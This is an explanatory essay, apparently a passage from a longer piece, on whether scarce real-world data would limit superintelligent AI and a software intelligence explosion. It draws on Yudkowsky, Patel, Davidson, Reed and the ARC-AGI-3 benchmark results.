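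Lee was answering Isaac King, who had commented on Lee's earlier essay about chess in Understanding AI. King argued that physics is also a set of fairly simple rules, and that the real world differs from chess mainly in having vastly more possible moves. Chess programs can't search every line of play either, so they concentrate on the promising ones. King also didn't see hidden information as a special obstacle, because a planner can assign probabilities to whatever it can't see.

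But a planner needs some source for those probabilities. A program that plays the video game StarCraft, one of King's examples, can learn what opponents tend to hide by playing the game many times. The Taiwan planner doesn't have many real wars to learn from. A commenter in Understanding AI, apparently King again, later accepts that a superintelligence would "certainly still need external data" for its simulations. The commenter says the remaining disagreement is about how much better these would be than human simulations.

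The philosopher Nick Bostrom answered Lee differently, saying that a more intelligent designer could choose designs that work whatever the values of the unknown quantities. The box robot could do this by fixing a wooden stop to the floor at the 50 cm line. A shove at 3.2 m/s would then carry the box to the stop on any floor with a friction coefficient up to 1.0, so the robot would not have to measure friction. Clever design can therefore remove some of the need for data, but the designer still has to know which unknowns the design must withstand, and may overlook one, such as sloshing fuel.

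In the chess essay, Lee also predicted that better learning algorithms would let future language models learn more from fewer documents, but he doubted that this would take them far beyond human knowledge. A physics student who reaches the frontier of the field after 20 textbooks would not become superhuman by reading 180 more, because those books would mostly repeat what she already knew. Another reader objected that nobody has ever reached the frontier of every field at once, and that someone who did could probably combine ideas in new ways. The objection is a good one when the necessary facts are already on record, as in Anthropic's search of DNA sequences, but it doesn't help with facts that nobody has observed.

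### What could a superintelligence learn from a falling apple?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made perhaps the boldest claim about learning from little data in his story *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, stars begin to flicker, sending one bit per second, and after a month and a half the 4.2 million bits form a picture. Humanity, which is much more intelligent than today, studies it for ten years before the next picture arrives. From a few such pictures, people work out much of the physics of the senders' universe. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently, and that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

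Yudkowsky accepts that one bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, so singling out one of a million equally likely hypotheses takes at least 20 bits. A webcam frame contains far more than 20 bits, but those bits help only if they would have been different under another hypothesis.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 that very few of the apple's bits would be. The frames show the apple accelerating downward, but they would look the same if the camera were in an accelerating spaceship, or if the ground exerted a constant force on everything. Einstein built general relativity on the fact that nobody inside a small closed room can tell gravity from steady acceleration. Filming two apples would not help much. At half a meter apart, they attract each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton, while a light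 breeze pushes on each with about 0.02 newtons.

To measure such a weak force, Henry Cavendish used a 160 kg ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure that kept out the wind. Choosing between Newton's theory and Einstein's took observations of Mercury, whose orbit departs from Newton's prediction by about a hundredth of a degree per century. The apple and grass in titotal's pictures were computer graphics made without either theory, so a system that deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about how they were produced.

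Yudkowsky's wording is more careful than this reply suggests, since he says general relativity might not be the leading hypothesis. A reasoner that listed every simple law could well have it on the list. The reasoner could then calculate that Mercury's orbit would distinguish general relativity from Newton's theory, and go straight to that observation. Better reasoning would save many experiments that way, but somebody would still have to observe Mercury.

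Computation sets another limit. An encrypted message may contain enough information to determine the original text, yet take too long to decode. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, argues that learners avoid some of this work by reusing what they already know, and that a superintelligence with no knowledge at all is therefore impossible. Real AI systems start with far more than three frames of an apple, since their training data include most of what people have written about physics, along with the observations of Mercury.

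### How much more data do AI systems need than people?

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a June 2026 essay published by Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel compares how much experience people and AI systems need. He assumes that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to about 210 million words over 18 years of 16-hour days.

| Skill | A person's experience | An AI system's experience |
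|---|---|---|
| Language | About 200 million words by adulthood | Tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens |
| Driving | About 20 hours of practice after 16 years of life | 1,000 to 10,000 times as much, even counting those 16 years |
| Operating a robot by remote control | A few hours | Millions of hours of demonstrations, still too few for complex, open-ended tasks |

For language, the ratio is between 50,000 and about a million. For driving, it depends on whether we count simulated miles. At 25 miles per hour, Waymo's 271 million driverless miles took about 11 million hours, which is only about 120 times the 93,000 or so waking hours in sixteen years. The ratio reaches the thousands if we include the 20 billion simulated miles that the company had reported by 2021. We can't tell from either figure how little practice would have been enough, and Waymo's software crashes less often than the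 average driver, let alone a beginner.

An essay on the forum LessWrong attributes most of the gap between people and learning programs to unfair comparisons, though the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes disputes the essay in its comments. People start with knowledge from evolution and childhood. In a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, players finished a simple video game in under two minutes. When the researchers disguised the objects, so that players could no longer recognize ladders and monsters, they took more than 20 minutes. Most of the disguises had little effect on a learning program in a related test, since it started without knowledge of what ladders are for.

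Patel doubts that evolution can explain so much. The human genome has about three billion letters, which fit in less than a gigabyte, while the parameters of a leading AI model take up terabytes. Evolution therefore cannot have stored the equivalent of a trained model, though it may have found good settings for the learning process. He also rejects the idea that sights and sounds give children the missing data, because people who are blind or deaf are just as intelligent as others. Dubey's experiment gives some support to both sides. Removing familiar cues slowed people down more than tenfold, which is small compared with the ratios in the table, but the players still knew a great deal about space, objects and cause and effect, so the experiment didn't measure the full effect of prior knowledge.

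Larger models could learn from less data, but existing methods would not close the gap. A formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to language models in 2022 gives the prediction error L as

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}}$$

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. When developers divide their computing budget between model size and data in the best way, the second term is about 0.82 times the third. An infinitely large model would remove the second term. The third could then grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the total error, which would allow about 8.5 times less data. Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that people must be using a different kind of learning.

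Replay and imagined practice can reduce the need for real experience much more. The LessWrong essay cites EfficientZero V2, a descendant of MuZero that plans with a learned model and goes back over old games with its latest version. With about two hours of play per Atari game, it scored above the human benchmark on average, though it did badly on some games where rewards are rare. MuZero used more than ten years of play per game, but it was tested on more games and scored much higher.

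Byrnes objects that such results don't make the comparison with people fairer. A person takes in nothing new while replaying a memory, so replay uses up waking hours that could have gone to new experience. He is right about the comparison, but his objection matters less to the question of how much real data is needed. A company with plenty of computers and few robots would gladly run a million imagined trials to avoid one real one, and Byrnes accepts that the method is valuable in such cases.

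AI systems can also learn within a prompt, without any change to their parameters. A language model will often use an unfamiliar notation correctly after seeing one example. The essay argues that a model that has learned good general concepts can pick up new tasks about as quickly as people do. Patel replies that developers still need hundreds of experts to produce examples for each professional skill, even after training a model on much of the internet. An educated person needs far fewer teachers to learn another programming language.

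Byrnes adds that no existing algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one existed, he says, somebody would have used it instead of Waymo's and Tesla's approaches. The essay's author replied that the main obstacle might be fitting a large enough model into a car. He gave a 60% chance that a much larger EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, which is still far more than 30 hours.

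### Could AI researchers in a data center invent a better learner?

In September 2026, Tom Davidson proposed a way around the gap in a Forethought paper, *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*. He expects AI systems to eventually match people at AI research and then improve AI software faster and faster on existing computers, which he calls a software intelligence explosion. One result would be an algorithm that learns at least as efficiently as people do. Companies would then use it to teach AI systems other kinds of work from a modest amount of real data.

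Davidson agrees with critics that trained networks often fail outside their training, but says that learning algorithms transfer much better. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm can learn both. Engineers developed the transformer for text, and it now also handles images, sound and robot control. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savanna, but people also use it to learn string theory.

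These examples show that one algorithm can learn in many fields, but not that it will need little data in each. AlphaZero needed millions of games to learn Go, and transformers need huge data sets for both images and text. Of Davidson's examples, only the human brain clearly combines breadth with efficiency. Algorithms can also fail to transfer between quite similar tasks. For example, MBPO worked on one set of simulated tasks but failed on several tasks from another set. DreamerV3 is a better example for Davidson, since it learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings.

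Tom Reed asks how researchers inside a data center could know which of two learning algorithms is better without real problems to test them on. Davidson proposes that they develop an algorithm on some digital tasks, such as coding and mathematics, and test it on very different ones, such as computer games and old government software. They would also use a few real tasks. He argues that an algorithm that did well across such large gaps would probably manage the further step to physical work. This is a reasonable answer, but the final step could still be the hardest, because a digital test can include only the kinds of noise and hidden information that its designers thought of.

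Reed also objects that the relevant data do not exist for most tasks, and a thousandfold gain in efficiency is useless with nothing to learn from. He guesses that if there had never been an internet, getting AI systems to write code as well as they do now would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labor. He argues that most jobs are in the position coding would have been in without the internet. The internet has a great deal of writing about running a company but hardly any complete records of somebody doing it, so training on that writing is like teaching AlphaZero with chess commentary instead of games.

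Davidson proposes recording people at work. If 1,000 people in each occupation wore cameras and recorded their screens for four months, an AI system would get over 300 years of experience in each job. He thinks that in competitive industries AI could learn to do most work within about a year of the explosion. He is most uncertain about whether companies would share their data, which often gives them an advantage over competitors. He suggests that AI companies could pay very high prices for the data, or train a separate system for each company and prevent competitors from using it.

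The figure of 300 years measures only the amount of experience. No recording would last longer than four months, so none would show how a decision turned out five years later. The recordings would also show what skilled people chose to do, so they would have the same problem as the recordings of the operator who adjusted his shoves to the floor. An AI system could avoid this problem by trying things for itself, as an apprentice does, but then it would need real practice as well as recordings.

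Statistics also limits how much any algorithm can learn from a given amount of data. Measuring a gripper's success rate to within one percentage point would still take thousands of attempts, unless the engineer had other evidence about the rate. Today's AI systems are far from such limits on most tasks, so a better algorithm could greatly reduce the data they need. It would help least in safety testing, where engineers already use their data efficiently and need many trials because failures are rare.

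### Would a shortage of data stop progress from accelerating?

Davidson divides data shortages into three kinds, which the table illustrates with the box robot.

| Shortage | What is missing | For the box robot | Davidson's view during the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | More data of a kind the developers already have | More pushes at the middle of one side | Not a serious problem |
| Quality | Better examples of the same skill | Pushes by a more skillful operator | Harder once AI is better than the best people |
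| Coverage | Examples of skills or situations not in the data | Pushes at the corner | A problem when AI invents new methods |

He does not worry much about the quantity of data because better software needs less data and computing to reach the same ability. Researchers can also reuse the same data in many experiments.

The quality of training examples is harder to improve beyond the human level. Today developers can pay experts for good examples, but nobody could supply examples better than the best expert's. AI systems would have to produce them by thinking longer or by practicing on problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. AlphaZero did this in chess, where the rules determine the result of every game, but a business plan is much harder to score.

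The coverage problem would arise in AI research itself. AI systems learned about the transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs written by people. If they invented a replacement, no such material would exist for it, and later systems might understand the new method less well than the old one. AI systems could write their own tutorials, but Davidson notes that AI-written material is often less effective for training than human writing.

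He concludes that these problems would slow progress but not stop it from accelerating. Each new method would arrive without tutorials, so each step would be slowed by about the same factor. If each step would have been shorter than the one before, that remains true when every step takes 50% longer. He would be surprised if the two problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

The arithmetic is right if the handicap is constant. Suppose the first step takes 12 months and each later step would take 70% as long as the one before. The table shows the length of several steps, in months, under different assumptions.

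| Step | No data problem | Each step 50% longer | Handicap grows by half at every step | Three months of data collection added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 18 | 18 | 15 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 12.6 | 18.9 | 11.4 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 8.8 | 19.8 | 8.9 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 21.9 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 27.9 | 3.5 |

If the handicap is a constant percentage, progress accelerates as Davidson says. If the handicap grows by half with each step, every step takes longer than the last, because 0.7 times 1.5 is more than 1. If each step needs a fixed three months of real data collection, progress speeds up at first but can never be faster than one step every three months.

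Davidson gives reasons to expect a constant handicap but no measurements. The handicap might shrink, since a learner that needed only a few examples would no longer depend on a large body of tutorials. It might also grow as AI systems' work moved further from anything people could check. A fixed delay is less likely in AI research than in biology or manufacturing, because a training run in a data center tests a new algorithm directly, although it still takes time. His case for acceleration is therefore much stronger for AI research than for physical work.

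It also depends on two conditions he states. He thinks a lack of data might significantly delay the point at which AI matches people at AI research, before any explosion begins. He also says a shortage of computing power could very plausibly prevent the explosion, even with enough data.

### Does ARC-AGI-3 show that AI can learn from little experience?

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests part of what Davidson's plan requires. An AI system has to work out unfamiliar games by playing them. People can solve all the games. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored below 1%, and in July Claude Opus 5 scored 30%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported two scores for OpenAI's model from September 3, 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the games) and 99.9%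 with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

The standard score is the one to compare with other companies' models. It is strong evidence that AI systems can learn an unfamiliar task by acting, at least in games like these. The model was the same in both tests, so the higher score shows how much performance depends on how a system keeps track of what it has seen. That supports Davidson's expectation that software alone could greatly improve learning within a prompt.

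The scores do not measure how much data Astra needed in total, because it had already been through a vast amount of training before it played the games, as *PhyPush* had before its single push. The scores are also weak evidence about physical or social tasks. The games run on a computer, where a mistake breaks nothing and the next observation arrives at once. A robot folding a towel must handle friction and stiffness it cannot see, and a negotiator faces people who may change their behavior in response to her. When an agent running the same model wrote control programs for real robot arms, fewer than half of its tasks worked in the end. That was a different kind of test, but it is closer to the work in dispute. The foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence.

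### Where the two sides agree

Hardly anyone in this dispute thinks that a superintelligence could do without real data. King's apparent concession and Davidson's recordings both imply that it would need some, and even Yudkowsky's superintelligence gets data from a webcam. Both camps also accept that successive rounds of experiments cause delays, and Transformer reports that both expect AI to need new methods of learning.

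They disagree mainly about how long it would take to develop the new methods and collect the data. Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, it would take months to gather enough data to begin. He expects the first attempt to fail, and thinks that many such delays would add several years. He also doubts that automated researchers would be good at inventing new methods. Davidson thinks they would be good at it, and that companies would pay whatever the data cost. By Transformer's account, the optimists think that AI could begin to transform the world within months of automating its own research, while the skeptics' estimates range from five years to 20 or more.
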